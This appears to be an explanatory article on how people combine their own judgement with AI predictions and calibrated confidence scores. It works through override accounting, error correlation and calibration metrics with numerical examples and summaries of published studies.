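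Results for human-AI teams more broadly vary a good deal by task. In the meta-analysis, teams did much worse than their better member working alone on yes-or-no questions such as the income task (*g* = −0.53), but not on questions with more categories (*g* = 0.11). Results improved over time, from −0.56 for experiments published in 2020 to 0.11 for those from the first half of 2023. Vaccaro and colleagues analysed each factor separately, so these differences might partly reflect how often the AI was the stronger member. Their search ended in June 2023, before many of today's AI systems existed.

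The average was −0.23 for both experts and non-experts. An expert who outperforms the AI may still gain from its advice, since teams did best when the person was the stronger member. But seeing the AI's confidence score may not add to that gain. In Tejeda Lemus and colleagues' experiment, people who were better than their AI made more mistakes when they could see its confidence.

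## Why can people follow the AI more selectively without the team becoming more accurate?

A person who makes the final decision can be more accurate than the AI only by overriding it when it is wrong. A confidence score can change how often she overrides the AI and in which cases. But on a yes-or-no question, a calibrated score never indicates that the opposite answer is more likely to be right. Any improvement over the AI has to come from her own knowledge and her ability to recognize when she has it.

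### Only overrides can beat the AI

On each case the AI is either right or wrong, and the person either follows or overrides it. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, use these four combinations to connect reliance with accuracy. Let *c* be the share of all cases where she follows the AI when it is right, *r* the share where she overrides it when it is right, and *w* the share where she overrides it when it is wrong. The AI alone is right on *c* + *r* of the cases. The team is right on *c* + *w*, because rejecting a wrong answer to a two-way question means giving the right one. Subtracting the first from the second gives

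joint accuracy − AI-alone accuracy = *w* − *r*

In the email example, the worker who saw scores overrode the filter on 15 of 100 emails. The filter was wrong on 6 of those and right on 9, so her accuracy was 77%, compared with 80% for the filter alone.

Schoeffer and colleagues apply the same accounting to an experiment by Liu and colleagues, in which the AI was right 67.4% of the time. Participants overrode the AI when it was wrong in 4.1% of all cases and when it was right in 10.0%, so their own accuracy was 61.5%. If they had chosen the same number of cases to override at random, those figures would have been about 4.6% and 9.5%, so their judgement about when to override was, if anything, slightly worse than chance.

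The identity also limits how accurate a person can be at a given level of reliance. Someone who overrides the AI on 5% of cases can move accuracy by at most five points in either direction. More overrides make the range much wider. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* gives the example of a person who follows an AI on two-thirds of cases when the AI is right on two-thirds. Her accuracy could be anything from 33.3% to 100%. But if she overrides a 75% accurate AI on more than half of cases, she must do worse than the AI alone, because it is wrong on only 25% of cases and most of her overrides must be mistakes.

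Now suppose that she follows the AI more often but can't tell good advice from bad. Let *h* be her accuracy alone, *a* the AI's accuracy, and *s* her switch rate, which is the same whether or not the AI is right. Then

joint accuracy = *h* + *s* × (*a* − *h*)

If the AI is more accurate than she is, her accuracy rises with *s* until it equals the AI's at *s* = 100%. Schoeffer and colleagues prove the equivalent result for people who see the AI's prediction from the start. To do better than the AI, she has to override it in some cases and be right in more than half of them.

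### Why a low score doesn't justify an override

A worker who knew nothing about an email except the AI's calibrated confidence score should accept every prediction, however low the score. Suppose the screen shows "phishing, 55%". "Genuine" is then the right answer for only 45% of these emails, so "phishing" is still the better choice. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) note in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* that the most accurate way to use a single calibrated probability is to choose whichever answer is above 50%. That answer is always the AI's own prediction.

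When there are more than two possible answers, the AI's confidence score can fall below 50%, meaning the AI is more likely to be wrong than right. But a person can't tell from the score which of the other answers to choose.

A person therefore needs some reason to favor her own answer before overriding the AI. In *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026) show that a system assigning each case to a person or a model should ideally choose the person only when her chance of being right is greater than the model's confidence in its top answer. They add that she can outperform an ideal model only if she has information it lacks. She might also outperform a real, imperfect model by making better use of the same information. Either way, she would need to know how accurate she is on cases where the model has that level of confidence.

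She can't reliably decide when to follow the filter by comparing its score with her overall accuracy. Suppose she knows that she gets 70 out of 100 emails right. The filter gives half of them a score of 80% and the other half 60%, and both scores are calibrated, so it also gets 70 right. If she follows the filter whenever its score is higher than her average, she will use its answer at 80% and her own at 60%. But if she is right on all 50 of the high-scoring emails and only 20 of the low-scoring ones, this policy gets 40 + 20 = 60 emails right, fewer than either of them would alone. The opposite policy would get 50 + 30 = 80 right.

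This case is contrived, but Peng and colleagues prove that the problem is general. Any fixed rule that turns two decision-makers' calibrated probabilities into an answer, such as "go with whoever is more confident", does worse than the less accurate of the two on some tasks, unless it practically always defers to the same decision-maker. The one exception is that deferring to someone who is completely certain is safe, because a calibrated decision-maker is never wrong when certain. Being 95% confident isn't enough, because such predictions may be right much less often in cases where the other decision-maker disagrees.

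The theorem shows that two calibrated numbers are not enough to choose between a person and an AI. One also has to know how their errors are related, for example from a record of past cases. The theorem is about guarantees, so it doesn't show that rules using only the two numbers usually fail.

### Five bands of cases

An illustrative example uses the five equal confidence bands and the average accuracies from the 2020 income experiment. The person's accuracy in each band is invented, but it falls as the AI's does. Within each band, her errors are independent of the AI's, so knowing that one of them is wrong about a case wouldn't help predict whether the other is.

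If the person and the AI make errors independently, they disagree on a share *a*(1 − *h*) + *h*(1 − *a*) of the cases in a band, and the person is right and the AI wrong on a share *h*(1 − *a*). Dividing the second share by the first gives the last column.

| AI's accuracy (and average score) | Person's accuracy | Cases on which they disagree | Disagreements on which the person is right |
|---|---|---|---|
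| 55% | 52% | 49.8% | 47.0% |
| 65% | 58% | 47.6% | 42.6% |
| 75% | 65% | 42.5% | 38.2% |
| 85% | 72% | 34.6% | 31.2% |
| 95% | 78% | 24.8% | 15.7% |
| **Average: 75%** | **65%** | **39.9%** | **37.5%** |

Even in the lowest confidence band, the person is right on only 47% of disagreements, so she would do a little better by switching to the AI's answer every time. The same is true in every other band. If she has only the confidence score to go by, her best policy is therefore to always follow the AI, which gives 75% accuracy, the same as the AI alone.

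If she instead uses the score as designers intend, following the AI in the top four bands and keeping her own answer in the lowest, she is right on

(52 + 65 + 75 + 85 + 95) / 5 = 74.4%

of cases. If she keeps her own answer in the lowest two bands, the figure is 73%. Her reliance now tracks the score closely, and yet she is less accurate than if she had ignored the score and accepted everything.

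This result depends on her being weak in the lowest band. If she were right on 70% of the cases there, handing the whole band over to her would give

(70 + 65 + 75 + 85 + 95) / 5 = 78%

which is three points better than the AI alone. The score would be the same in both situations, and so would her response to it.

On 14.9% of all cases, the AI is wrong and the person's first answer is right. If she could override the AI on exactly those cases, joint accuracy would be almost 90%. But the confidence score only sorts cases into bands, and in every band harmful overrides outnumber useful ones.

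### What more selective following is worth

People in experiments don't usually follow the AI every time. Suppose a person without scores switches to the AI's answer in 40% of disagreements in every band. By the formula above, joint accuracy is 65 + 0.4 × 10 = 69%.

Suppose that showing the score then raises her switch rate by 30 points in the top two bands and leaves it unchanged elsewhere. This resembles the pattern in the income experiment, though the size of the rise is invented. The AI's lead over her is 13 points in one of these bands and 17 in the other, so her overall accuracy rises by

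0.30 × (13 + 17) / 5 = 1.8 points

to 70.8%. High-confidence disagreements are fairly rare, so in a set of 40 cases she makes only about 1.4 more switches than before. On average, about 1.1 of these lead to a right answer and 0.35 away from one.

Being selective helps her somewhat here, because with the score she switches more on disagreements where the AI has a larger lead. The same number of extra switches, spread evenly over all disagreements, would have gained her only 0.9 points. But being selective only lets her reach the AI's accuracy with fewer switches, and she could have reached it without any score.

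Responding to low scores doesn't help either. If her switch rate also falls by 30 points in the lowest band, she loses about 0.2 points, because the AI is slightly better than she is even there. So in this example, calibrating her trust brings a small gain at high scores but a small loss at low ones.

| How the person decides | Joint accuracy |
|---|---|
| Always keeps her own answer | 65.0% |
| Switches on 40% of disagreements in every band | 69.0% |
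| Switches on 70% in the top two bands and 40% elsewhere | 70.8% |
| Keeps her own answer in the lowest two bands, follows the AI elsewhere | 73.0% |
| Keeps her own answer in the lowest band, follows the AI elsewhere | 74.4% |
| Always follows the AI | 75.0% |

### An experiment could easily miss the gain

A gain of 1.8 points is hard to detect. Suppose that 36 people see the scores and 36 don't, as in the income experiment, and that each decides 40 cases. Each group then makes 1,440 final decisions. The standard error of the difference between the groups, which is roughly how far chance typically moves it, is

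√[(0.201 + 0.189) / 1,440] ≈ 0.016, or 1.6 points

The two numbers in the bracket are averages of *p*(1 − *p*) over the five bands, where *p* is joint accuracy in a band. The first is without the score and the second is with it. The expected gain is therefore slightly larger than one standard error, and a result usually has to be about two standard errors to count as significant. An experiment of this size would detect the gain roughly one time in five. To detect it four times in five, researchers would need about 240 people in each group.

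These figures are optimistic because they leave out differences in skill between participants, which would add noise. A larger experiment might well detect the gain, but the team in the example would still be about four points less accurate than the AI.

Small samples can mislead in the other direction too. Schoeffer and colleagues calculate how often someone who can't tell right predictions from wrong ones would beat the AI by luck. If the AI is right on 7 of 10 cases and the person overrides three at random, the chance of beating it is about 18%. If the AI is right on 60 of 100 cases and the person overrides five at random, the chance is about 31%. We should therefore expect an occasional team to outperform its AI even if nobody on any team can tell which predictions are right.

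### Adding the person's own confidence

So far the person has used only the score and her own yes-or-no answer. She also has some idea of how sure she is, and this can justify an override. Suppose that phishing and genuine emails are equally common, the filter says "phishing, 55%" and her own reading makes her 65% sure that the email is genuine. If both figures are calibrated and come from independent evidence, the odds in favour of "genuine" are

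(65 / 35) × (45 / 55) ≈ 1.52

which is a probability of about 60%. She should keep her answer. Under these conditions, the rule is simply to override when she is surer than the AI. The theorem of Peng and colleagues doesn't stand in the way, because knowing that the evidence is independent is just the kind of extra knowledge it calls for.

In the five-band example, suppose that she can pick out a third of the disagreements in the lowest band on which she is right 65% of the time. Overriding on those and following the AI everywhere else adds

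0.498 × (1/3) × (0.65 − 0.35) / 5 ≈ 0.010

or about one point, which brings the team to 76%. She does have to pick out the right third. She is right on 47% of the band's disagreements overall, so on the remaining two-thirds she must be right only 38% of the time. If she overrides on all of them, she is back at 74.4%.

Even a one-point gain is a generous estimate for the lowest band. For her confidence to add that much, if errors are also independent within each group of cases, she would have to be right on her own in about 69% of the cases where she is more confident and 43% of the rest, which is worse than a coin toss. Hard cases can mislead people that badly, but if she never does worse than chance, her confidence could add less than 0.4 points in this band.

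She could gain more in the other bands if her confidence matched her accuracy very closely. Suppose that on every case she is either certain and right or merely guessing. If she overrode the AI only when certain, she would add about five points across the five bands combined. Peng and colleagues suggest a similar division of labour, in which one side makes the decisions and the other corrects only obvious mistakes. A person whose confidence was a less reliable sign of being right would gain much less.

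An exploratory analysis in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) suggests that people's confidence in their own answers may affect how willing they are to adopt a conflicting AI prediction. But as the paper points out, resisting the AI helps only when the AI is wrong. A person who is confident in a wrong answer will reject the AI's prediction even when it is correct.

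In theory, adding a person's judgment to the AI's should nearly always improve accuracy. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) models a person who weighs her own evidence and the AI's perfectly, allowing for any overlap between them. She is always more accurate than the AI alone unless its evidence already includes all of hers. This doesn't contradict the argument about scores, because she knows the strength of both her own evidence and the AI's on each case.

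The gains are much harder to find in real data. Kong and colleagues analysed the answers of 315 online workers to multiple-choice questions in maths, physics and moral reasoning. Workers who had help from GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, followed it on 70% of disagreements and were right 85.1% of the time, against 88.4% for the model alone. They then simulated a rule that chose between the two answers using the worker's stated confidence and the model's measured accuracy on each question. The rule followed GPT-4o on about 92% of disagreements and raised accuracy to 87.7%. As with the trust shift in the five-band example, the team closed most of its accuracy gap with the AI but didn't pass it. The rule's few remaining overrides probably did slightly more harm than good.

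Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tested giving people the questions on which an AI is unsure. They compared answers from more than 420 people with those of GPT-5-mini on questions about general knowledge, long documents, deception and other subjects. Their rules sent a question to people when the AI's confidence was low, and some rules also considered the people's own confidence. This raised accuracy from 68.9% for the AI alone to 69.3%. There was little room for improvement because people were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of the questions. On a subset chosen because the AI was least confident, people were right 28.4% of the time and the AI 37.7%. Both figures can be this low because these questions often had more than two possible answers.

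Xu and colleagues also showed people the AI's two most likely answers to these low-confidence questions, with a short explanation of each. People's accuracy rose to 38.3%, about the same as the AI's. Most of the improvement came from questions on which the AI suggested the right answer, and people did not improve significantly when its suggestions were wrong.

People may still know things that neither confidence figure captures. Kong and colleagues ran the same simulation for workers who had help from Llama-3.1-8b, a much weaker model. This time the rule did 1.4 points worse than the workers' actual decisions. They attribute this to the rule using only the two confidence figures, while the workers could also read the model's answer and judge its reasoning.

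## Do people and models find the same cases hard?

People and models are often unsure, and less accurate, on the same cases, though how closely they match depends on the task. Zhang and colleagues suggested this shared uncertainty as the reason their participants' decisions did not improve. Later data show that people's accuracy tends to fall where the AI's confidence is low. But in one large study people still did better than the AI on those cases, so shared uncertainty does not always rule out a gain.

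### The explanation, premise by premise

The explanation needs four things to be true:

1. The AI is less accurate when its score is low.
2. People are also less accurate on those cases.
3. Their accuracy falls so far that they are no better than the AI there.
4. People can't pick out the low-score cases on which they happen to be right.

If all four conditions hold, a person who follows the AI when its confidence score is high and her own judgment when it is low can't be more accurate than the AI, however carefully she reads the scores.

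A person and an AI can find the same cases hard even though the person is more accurate on those cases. Suppose the AI is 95% accurate when its confidence is high and 55% accurate when it is low, while the person's accuracy falls from 90% to 65% on the same cases. She should still take over the low-confidence cases, because she is right more often than the AI on them.

The income data fit the first three premises, since people were less accurate than the AI in every confidence band. The fourth is harder to check because it requires knowing how sure people were of their own answers and how often they were right when they felt sure.

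### Why the same cases would be hard

Some outcomes are hard for everyone to predict. Two people with the same age, job, education and working hours can earn very different amounts. If 55 of every 100 people with a given profile earn more than $50,000, the best answer is "more", which is right 55% of the time. Nobody who sees only the profile can do better on average. If all of the AI's low confidence scores arose this way, people could not beat it on those cases without information beyond the profile.

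A low confidence score can also reflect the model's limits. Its training data may have included few similar examples, or it may lack a fact needed to decide the case. A person might do better on such a case, but a single percentage doesn't show whether the case is hard for people too.

People and models are more likely to find the same cases hard when they are given the same inputs. In the income experiment, both had the same eight attributes. Next to each attribute, Zhang and colleagues also showed people how many in ten with that value earned more than $50,000, calculated from the model's training data. For executives and managers, the figure was 5. The researchers meant these figures to stand in for the reference material an expert might have, but the figures probably also drew people's judgements closer to the model's.

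Shared evidence can do further damage if people don't notice that it is shared. A worker who distrusts an email because of its odd sender address may take the AI's "phishing" as independent confirmation, when the AI has reacted to the same address. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) gives the expected loss of a person who double-counts in this way:

loss = 1/*T* + 2*λτ*ᴬ/*T*², where *T* = *τ*⁰ + *τ*ᴴ + *τ*ᴬ

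Here *τ*⁰, *τ*ᴴ and *τ*ᴬ are the precision of the prior knowledge, the person's evidence and the AI's evidence, and *λ* measures the overlap. The AI's loss alone is 1/(*τ*⁰ + *τ*ᴬ). If prior knowledge is negligible, comparing the two shows that the team beats the AI only when

*λ* < *τ*ᴴ(*τ*ᴴ + *τ*ᴬ) / 2*τ*ᴬ²

For such a person, the limit on overlap falls as the AI's evidence becomes more precise. The limit is 1 when the person and the AI have equally precise evidence, 0.375 when the AI's is twice as precise, and about 0.16 when it is four times as precise.

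Finally, people and models may rely on the same familiar cues, and both struggle when those cues are missing or conflict. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) compared language models' labels with the consensus of human annotators. The models' error rates ranged from 3.8% to 10.1% where the annotators were confident and from 23.8% to 47.6% where the annotators were unsure. The unsure group had only 21 samples. Errors in that group were disagreements with people who had doubts themselves, so part of the pattern comes from unreliable reference answers.

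### Distorted photographs

In *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022) measured how similarly people and image classifiers respond to the same photographs. Their dataset, later known as ImageNet-16H, has 1,200 photographs in 16 categories, each at four levels of distortion. The 145 participants named the category and rated their confidence as low, medium or high. Five classifiers, each trained to four different degrees on distorted images, gave a probability for every category.

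A computer program then combined one person's answer with one classifier's. The program's model gives each of them a hidden score for every category, which tends to be higher for the true one. The person usually names the category with her highest score, and her confidence rating reflects how high that score is. The program used photographs with known answers to estimate how good the person and the classifier were and how strongly their scores were correlated. It then calculated the most probable category for a new photograph, given both answers.

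The correlation was about 0.4 between a person and a classifier, about 0.7 between two people, and between 0.65 and 0.75 for two classifiers. These are correlations between hidden scores, not between errors. They show that people and classifiers overlapped, but less than two people or two classifiers did.

In Steyvers and colleagues' model, combining two equally able members multiplies the strength of their evidence by

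√[2 / (1 + *ρ*)]

where *ρ* is the correlation between their hidden scores. At 0.4 the evidence becomes about 20% stronger, and at 0.7 only about 8%. A second opinion from a different kind of observer is therefore worth more, as long as that observer is good enough.

A mixed pair, one person and one classifier, counted as complementary if it beat both a pair of people and a pair of classifiers. If the pairs are combined well, this test is stricter than beating each member alone. Mixed pairs passed only when the person and the classifier were about equally accurate. AlexNet, an older classifier, was often so weak that adding a second person worked better. The theory predicts that a large enough gap in accuracy would prevent the mixed pair from winning even if there were no correlation between the person and the classifier.

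The program did better when it used confidence as well as answers. On the most distorted photographs, mixed pairs were right 63.6% of the time when the program used only their answers. Adding the person's confidence raised this to 68.6%, adding the classifier's raised it to 70.7%, and adding both raised it to 72.2%. In the later experiment by Tejeda Lemus and colleagues, people who saw a classifier's confidence for similar photographs gained much less, and some did worse. The program had an advantage over them because it had learned from known answers how much weight to give each member's confidence.

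*Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* adapts the same method to language models and again estimates the human–machine correlation from data. The method can therefore be used even when people and models aren't independent, as long as someone has measured that correlation.

### How people do when the AI is unsure

Two recent studies report people's accuracy on the cases where an AI had low confidence. Both combined several people's answers by majority vote:

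| Study | People, all cases | AI, all cases | People, AI unsure | AI, AI unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues: checking facts | 80.6% | 87.7% | 71.3% | 60.5% |
| Xu and colleagues: mixed questions | 49.9% | 68.9% | 28.4% | 37.7% |

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, asked people and an AI to judge whether sentences written by Gemini, Google's language model, were accurate. Both could search the web. The AI's confidence was 62% or lower on 280 of the 1,918 sentences. People were about 11 points less accurate on these sentences than on the rest, and the AI was about 32 points less accurate. The sentences that were hard for the AI therefore tended to be harder for people too, but the overlap isn't strong enough to satisfy the third premise.

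Giving those 280 sentences to people therefore raised overall accuracy by 1.6 points to 89.3%, because people were 10.8 points more accurate than the AI on that 14.6% of the sentences. Jain and colleagues picked the 62% cut-off because it was among the best on the same data, so the result may slightly overstate the gain. But other cut-offs below 74% also beat the AI, and when more practised raters repeated the task, the 62% cut-off gave 90.3%. The raters worked without seeing the AI's answer or score, so the study shows that handing low-confidence cases to people can improve accuracy, but not that displaying a score would lead people to take over those cases.

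The result from Xu and colleagues looks more like the income experiment, since people were less accurate than the AI even where the AI was unsure. But part of the apparent fall in accuracy comes from how they chose the low-confidence questions. They took the 10% of questions with the lowest AI confidence from most datasets, but 20% from BIG-Bench, a collection of reasoning puzzles that people answered correctly only 29.7% of the time. Hard puzzles therefore made up a larger share of the low-confidence set than of the full set.

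Much of the difference between the studies probably comes from the kinds of question they used. A careful rater with a search engine can check a factual claim that was hard for the AI. The mixed questions included expert-level science, where lay people could add little. Even so, Xu and colleagues found differences between people and the AI within some tasks. In conversations where one party had a hidden agenda, people noticed social manipulation more readily, while the AI was better at spotting technical threats.

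### Shared uncertainty is different from shared errors

A worker and a filter may both be unsure about the same emails but get different ones wrong. They can also make the same error while both are certain, for example if a well-made fake login page fools them both. The alignment of error boundaries that Zhang and colleagues describe is unrelated to human-alignment, which is a condition on how outcomes vary with the person's and the AI's confidence.

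Error correlation measures shared errors directly. It is the correlation, across cases, between the person being wrong and the AI being wrong. If *e*ᴴ and *e*ᴬ are their error rates and *ρ* is now the error correlation, then

share both wrong = *e*ᴴ*e*ᴬ + *ρ* × √[*e*ᴴ(1 − *e*ᴴ) × *e*ᴬ(1 − *e*ᴬ)]

Now imagine a perfect chooser, someone who always picks the right answer when either the person or the AI has given it. She fails only when both are wrong, so her accuracy is the ceiling for any way of choosing between the two answers. With the accuracies from the income experiment, 65% for people and 75% for the AI, the ceiling is:

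| Error correlation | Both wrong | Perfect chooser |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent errors) | 9% | 91% |
| 0.5 | 19% | 81% |
| 0.79 (every AI error is also a human error) | 25% | 75% |

In the five-band example, the correlation between the person's errors and the model's is only about 0.06, and someone who always picked the correct answer when either gave it would be right about 90% of the time. Yet the person never has a reason to override the model based on its confidence score.

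Shared uncertainty alone produces little error correlation here. Suppose the person were exactly as accurate as the AI in every band, from 55% to 95%, so that both found the same cases hard. If their errors were otherwise independent, the error correlation would be only 0.11. A low error correlation therefore doesn't rule out shared uncertainty, and a high one usually means that the two are making the same specific mistakes or that the cases vary enormously in difficulty.

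*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) measured error correlation across 3,957 questions, combining three people's answers to each. The tasks included checking facts, spotting lies and judging whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe. Errors had a correlation of 0.41 between people and an AI model, compared with 0.60 between two models, Sonnet and Gemini. People were right on about 76% of the questions that Sonnet got right but only 37% of those it got wrong.

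People alone were right on 62.5% of the questions and Sonnet on 65.3%. Always choosing the correct answer when either had it would still have raised accuracy to 78.0%, almost 13 points above Sonnet alone. If their errors had been independent, that figure would have been about 87%, so overlapping errors reduced the possible gain by roughly nine points. Shi and colleagues then tested 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and human–AI pairing. For each, they used whichever rule for choosing between the answers had done best on the test questions. Even these rules were, on average, 0.3 points less accurate than the better of the person and the AI alone.

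The pooled correlation also averages over large differences between tasks. Shi and colleagues' results for Qwen3.5-9B, a smaller model, imply an error correlation of about 0.5 on Liar's Bench, a test of detecting lies by AI models. The correlation was only about 0.1 on SHADE-Arena, which tests whether people and models can spot sabotage by an AI agent. People were right on many SHADE-Arena questions that the model got wrong, so a perfect chooser would have been right 84% of the time, 20 percentage points more than the model. The best rule tested gained only three points, which could easily be chance with 105 questions.

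### Is there a critical error correlation?

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, claim that a team can beat both of its members when the correlation between their errors is below a critical value *ρ*\*, but that at or above *ρ*\* no rule based on the two answers and their confidence scores can do so. If both members have accuracy *a*, they put *ρ*\* at roughly *a*.

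The formulas don't withstand simple checks. Guo, Wu and Yiu give the best possible team accuracy below the limit as

*a*(team) = *a*\* + *e*\* × Φ[(*d* − *κ*) / √2]

where *a*\* and *e*\* are the accuracy and error rate of the better member. The symbol *d* is the lower of the two members' discrimination, and *κ* is a correction that equals zero when errors are independent. Φ is the standard normal distribution function, and Φ(0) = 0.5. Take two members who each decide by tossing a fair coin, so that *d* = 0. The formula gives

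0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75

Two coin tosses are unrelated to whether an email is phishing, so no rule could use them to classify 75% of emails correctly. The example is within the theory's intended range, because the paper describes its formula for the threshold as exact close to chance.

Guo, Wu and Yiu's text is also inconsistent with their threshold. They write that higher accuracy makes complementarity harder and that near-perfect members need almost uncorrelated errors. But if *ρ*\* is roughly *a*, the correlation limit rises with accuracy, so near-perfect members could achieve complementarity at almost any error correlation.

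The impossibility claim conflicts with the formula Steyvers and colleagues use for combined evidence. Under that formula, two equally able members always gain something unless their evidence is perfectly correlated. Suppose each is right 80% of the time and their evidence has a correlation of 0.97. Their error correlation is then about 0.83, above the supposed limit of 0.8. If their confidence reveals the strength of their evidence exactly, averaging that evidence still raises accuracy to about 80.2%, a tiny gain that should be impossible under the theorem.

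Guo, Wu and Yiu also tested the limit on ImageNet-16H. Pairs below it gained 4.2 points on average, while pairs above it gained 0.3, which was not statistically significant. The paper reports 4,000 human–AI pairs, although 145 people and 20 models can form only 2,900. The data are consistent with gains shrinking as errors overlap more, which the perfect-chooser formula already implies, but they are poor evidence for a cut-off at any particular value.

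### Telling the explanations apart

Factors other than shared uncertainty could explain why showing confidence rarely improves joint accuracy. People may be too inaccurate overall. They may have useful knowledge but be unable to tell when it is better than the AI's, as the SHADE-Arena results suggest. Or they may know when to override the AI but still respond badly to its confidence score.

Advice can also create shared errors. When raters saw three candidate answers from Sonnet, they were right on only 20.6% of the questions that Sonnet got wrong, compared with 36.7% without help. Shi and colleagues had no record of assigning raters to these conditions at random, so the advice may not account for the whole difference. Advice can't explain the income result, because people there gave their own answer to each profile before seeing the AI's.

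Prompting an AI to think differently from people seems unlikely to stop it from sharing their errors, because a prompt doesn't give the model facts it never had. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) tried this on real forecasting tasks, for example by asking language models to argue against people's reasoning or to rely on different information. Some prompts changed the correlation between human and model errors, but it went from positive to negative in only one of 12 combinations of prompt and task. A negative correlation is a demanding target, since combining human and model judgments can still improve accuracy when their errors overlap somewhat.

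A better test would give people information that the model lacks and concentrate its value on the model's low-confidence cases. In the five-band example, suppose that the extra information raises the person's accuracy in the lowest band from 52% to 72%. Her average rises from 65% to 69%. If she keeps her own answers in that band and follows the AI elsewhere, the team is right on

(72 + 65 + 75 + 85 + 95) / 5 = 78.4%

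of cases. Now suppose that a comparison group gets information that raises accuracy by four points in every band. Their average is also 69%, but they beat the AI by only one point in the lowest band and nowhere else. The same strategy gives them 75.2%, against 75% for the AI alone.

If shared uncertainty is the main obstacle, showing the score should help the first group much more than the second. If overall skill matters instead, the two groups should do about equally well. If people in the first group give first answers that are more accurate than the AI's in the lowest band, but still fail to beat it when they see the score, the problem is how they use the score or judge their own answers.

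To run this test on the income task, researchers could withhold an attribute that affects the model's predictions more than marital status did, and select profiles on which the model is confident with the attribute but unsure without it. Participants should see the attribute on every profile, because showing it only on the difficult ones would reveal when the AI was unsure. Half of each group should work without the confidence score. If they do as well as the other half, the gain comes from the extra information rather than the score.

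## What is the difference between a calibrated score and one that separates right from wrong?

Calibration alone doesn't make a score useful. A model that is right on 75% of cases could show "75%" beside every prediction. That score would be perfectly calibrated, but it would give people no reason to doubt one prediction more than another. To help them decide when to override the AI, a score also has to discriminate between right and wrong predictions. Experiments on calibration often change discrimination too, so it is hard to tell which of the two affected people's decisions.

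### Measuring calibration and discrimination

To check calibration, researchers sort predictions into bins by score, such as 50–60% and 60–70%. They then compare the average score in each bin with the share of its predictions that were correct. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, with larger bins counting for more:

ECE = Σ (*n*ₘ / *n*) × |accuracyₘ − scoreₘ|

*n* is the number of predictions, and *n*ₘ is the number in bin *m*. If predictions with scores around 90% are right only 70% of the time, their bin has a gap of 20 points.

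Expected calibration error (ECE) depends on how predictions are grouped into bins. Suppose a model shows 95% on cases where it is right 55% of the time, and 55% on an equal number of cases where it is right 95% of the time. Its scores are misleading, but if all its predictions go into one bin, the ECE is zero, because the average score and the accuracy are both 75%. A score can also be calibrated over all cases but miscalibrated for particular groups of them, which is the problem multicalibration addresses.

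Discrimination depends only on the order of the scores. Researchers usually measure it by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUROC. For each cut-off score, the curve plots the share of correct predictions above it against the share of wrong predictions above it. The area under the curve is the chance that a randomly chosen correct prediction has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. An AUROC of 0.5 means the scores carry no information about which predictions are right, and an AUROC of 1 means every correct prediction scores higher than every wrong one.

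Machine-learning papers often report a different AUROC, which measures how well a classifier separates two kinds of case, such as phishing and genuine emails. *Beyond Accuracy* (Li and Steyvers, 2025) points out that this AUROC does not measure how well confidence separates right predictions from wrong ones.

A score can separate right answers from wrong ones perfectly and still be badly calibrated. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) gives the example of an AI that reports 100% confidence in every correct answer and 99% in every wrong one. The AUROC is 1, but a person who took the numbers literally would accept nearly all the wrong answers.

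### Three models that are right 75% of the time

Suppose three models each get 75% of a set of emails right. Model A shows 75% confidence on every email. Models B and C are right on 95% of an easy half of the emails and 55% of a hard half. Model B shows those figures as its confidence, while model C shows 99% on the easy half and 80% on the hard half.

About 63% of model B's correct predictions are on easy emails, compared with only 10% of its wrong ones. A random correct prediction therefore scores higher than a random wrong one 57% of the time, and the two tie about 39% of the time. Counting ties as half gives

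AUROC = 0.57 + 0.39 / 2 ≈ 0.77

Model C has the same AUROC because it puts the emails in the same order.

The Brier score reflects both calibration and discrimination. It is the average squared difference between the score and the result, where a correct prediction counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower is better. Forecasters split it into three parts:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

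Reliability is the average squared gap between each score and the accuracy of the predictions given that score. Despite the name, a lower value is better. Resolution is the average squared gap between the accuracy at each score and the overall accuracy, so it is zero for a score that never varies. Uncertainty depends only on the overall accuracy, and for all three models it is 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875.

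| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores shown (easy half, hard half) | 75%, 75% | 95%, 55% | 99%, 80% |
| ECE | 0 | 0 | 0.145 |
| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Reliability | 0 | 0 | 0.032 |
| Resolution | 0 | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| Brier score | 0.1875 | 0.1475 | 0.180 |

Model B has the same ECE as model A, although only model B's score gives any information about individual emails. Model B also has the same AUROC as model C, even though model C's scores are much higher than its accuracy on hard emails.

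Recalibration could turn model C into model B by replacing 99% with 95% and 80% with 55%. Methods such as Platt scaling do this by fitting a curve to past predictions with known outcomes. Recalibration couldn't turn model A into model B, because model A gives every email the same score. Li and Steyvers note that developers can often repair calibration after training a model, but typically have to change its design or training to improve discrimination.

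### What a person gains from each score

Suppose a worker is right on 60% of the emails in each half and uses only the score to choose between her answer and the AI's. With model A, she should follow every prediction, because the score is always 75%, which is higher than her 60%. Her accuracy is then 75%, the same as the AI's.

With model B, she should follow the AI on the easy half and keep her own answers on the hard half, where the AI is right only 55% of the time. She is then right on

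(95 + 60) / 2 = 77.5%

of emails, better than either of them alone.

Model C could help her just as much, but not if she takes its numbers at face value. Both 99% and 80% are higher than her own 60%, so she would follow every prediction and be right 75% of the time. To do better, she would have to learn that predictions scored 80% are right only 55% of the time. She could learn this from feedback, though perhaps not quickly. After 20 hard emails, she would have seen about 11 correct predictions instead of the 16 she would expect from the scores.

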